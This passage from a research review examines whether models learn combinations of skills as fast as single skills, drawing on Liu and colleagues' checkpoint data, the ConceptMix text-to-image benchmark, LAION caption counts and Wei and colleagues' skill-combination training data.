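Arora and Goyal claim that competence at combinations of skills emerges at essentially the same rate as competence at single skills. The closest available test is Liu and colleagues' record of when models learn simple and composite tasks. In 54 of 76 cases, models reached the accuracy threshold on the composite task no earlier than on its components. In 19 cases they reached it before one of the components, and in three, all of which involved finding the first letter of a word, they reached it before both.

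"No earlier" includes cases in which a composite and its components crossed the threshold at the same checkpoint, and the checkpoints were about 20 billion training tokens apart. The 54 cases therefore show that composites rarely cross the threshold before their components, but not how much later they cross it.

Some delay would occur even if the model had nothing more to learn about combining the components, because a composite answer is correct only if every step is correct. The 22 exceptions show that a composite task can be easier for a model than one of its supposed parts, which contradicts the simple multiplication rule.

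Tasks appeared in a similar order across models when Liu and colleagues used fixed accuracy thresholds, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. The agreement was much weaker when they measured each model against its own best performance.

They also used other tasks with similar internal representations in the model to predict how accuracy on a composite task would develop during training. Predictions based on simple tasks alone had a larger error in every model, by an average of 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. Composite tasks therefore seem to have something in common that their components lack. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' idea of a general ability to combine skills, though it could also reflect the shared difficulty of two-step tasks.

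### Combining concepts in images

*ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) adapted Skill-Mix to models that generate images from text. For each prompt, a program draws one object and between one and seven extra concepts, which can be further objects, colours, numbers, shapes, sizes, textures, styles or spatial relationships. GPT-4o turns the object and concepts into a description, which may be unrealistic, such as a horse made of glass. GPT-4o then answers a yes-or-no question about each concept in the resulting image. An image earns full marks only if every concept is present.

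Wu and colleagues tested eight models with 300 prompts at each level. They report performance below 25 per cent with three extra concepts and below 10 per cent with four. DALL·E 3, the strongest model, did better but still did poorly with five. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored close to zero with only three. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores don't show how well current image generators perform.

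The grades are more reliable than those of the first Skill-Mix study. Ten people judged 350 images, five to each image. GPT-4o agreed with the majority 81 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent agreement between pairs of human judges. With seven extra concepts, however, people gave much higher scores than GPT-4o, perhaps because they overlooked missing details.

Many of the concepts in an image don't depend on each other, so a model can get a colour wrong and still get the number of objects right. But it must also attach each property to the right object. An image of a red cube next to a blue ball uses the same concepts as one of a blue cube next to a red ball, so a graph that recorded only the concepts would represent both images identically. The skill graph has the same problem with two Countdown patterns that use the same operations.

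### How unevenly do real skills occur together?

To find the cause of the low scores, Wu and colleagues examined LAION, a large collection of captioned images that developers use to train image models. They sampled 1,000 captions, of which 882 mentioned an object. Colour appeared in 476 of these and style in 269, but shape appeared in only 24 and spatial relationships in 20. If shape and spatial relationships occurred independently, only about one caption in 1,600 would contain both. On average, a caption contained 2.75 of the eight kinds of concept.

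The common kinds of concept were also the easiest to draw. With one extra concept, DALL·E 3 had perfect scores for colour and style but only 0.61 for spatial relationships. This fits Arora and Goyal's expectation that models learn frequent skills sooner, though colours may also be easier to draw for other reasons. Success on a training distribution may not carry over to a test of random combinations, because ConceptMix asks for shapes and spatial relationships far more often than the captions mention them, and the theory's guarantee gives rare combinations very little weight.

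For language, Wei and colleagues state that combinations of skills follow a power law, in which a few combinations are very common and most are extremely rare. They support this with general studies of power laws and do not report counts of skill combinations, although their method starts from such counts. They label the skills in a set of instructions, count how often each pair occurs together, and group skills that tend to occur together into a hierarchy. They then choose new combinations that are varied but still related, and have a language model write training examples for them.

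On WildBench, a test based on difficult requests from real users, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 34.2 before this training and 36.3 afterwards. After training on 4,000 examples from *Instruct-SkillMix*, which pairs skills at random, it scored 30.8. The effect of skill choice is clearer from a comparison within Wei and colleagues' own method. When they maximised variety without keeping the skills related, the score fell to 29.3.

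Wei and colleagues attribute the damage to incoherent combinations. If they are right, real requests tend to combine skills that belong together, which is evidence against random mixing across all language. Arora and Goyal's separate clusters for different subjects could accommodate some of this pattern. Published counts of how often skills occur together within a subject would show whether they mix almost randomly there.
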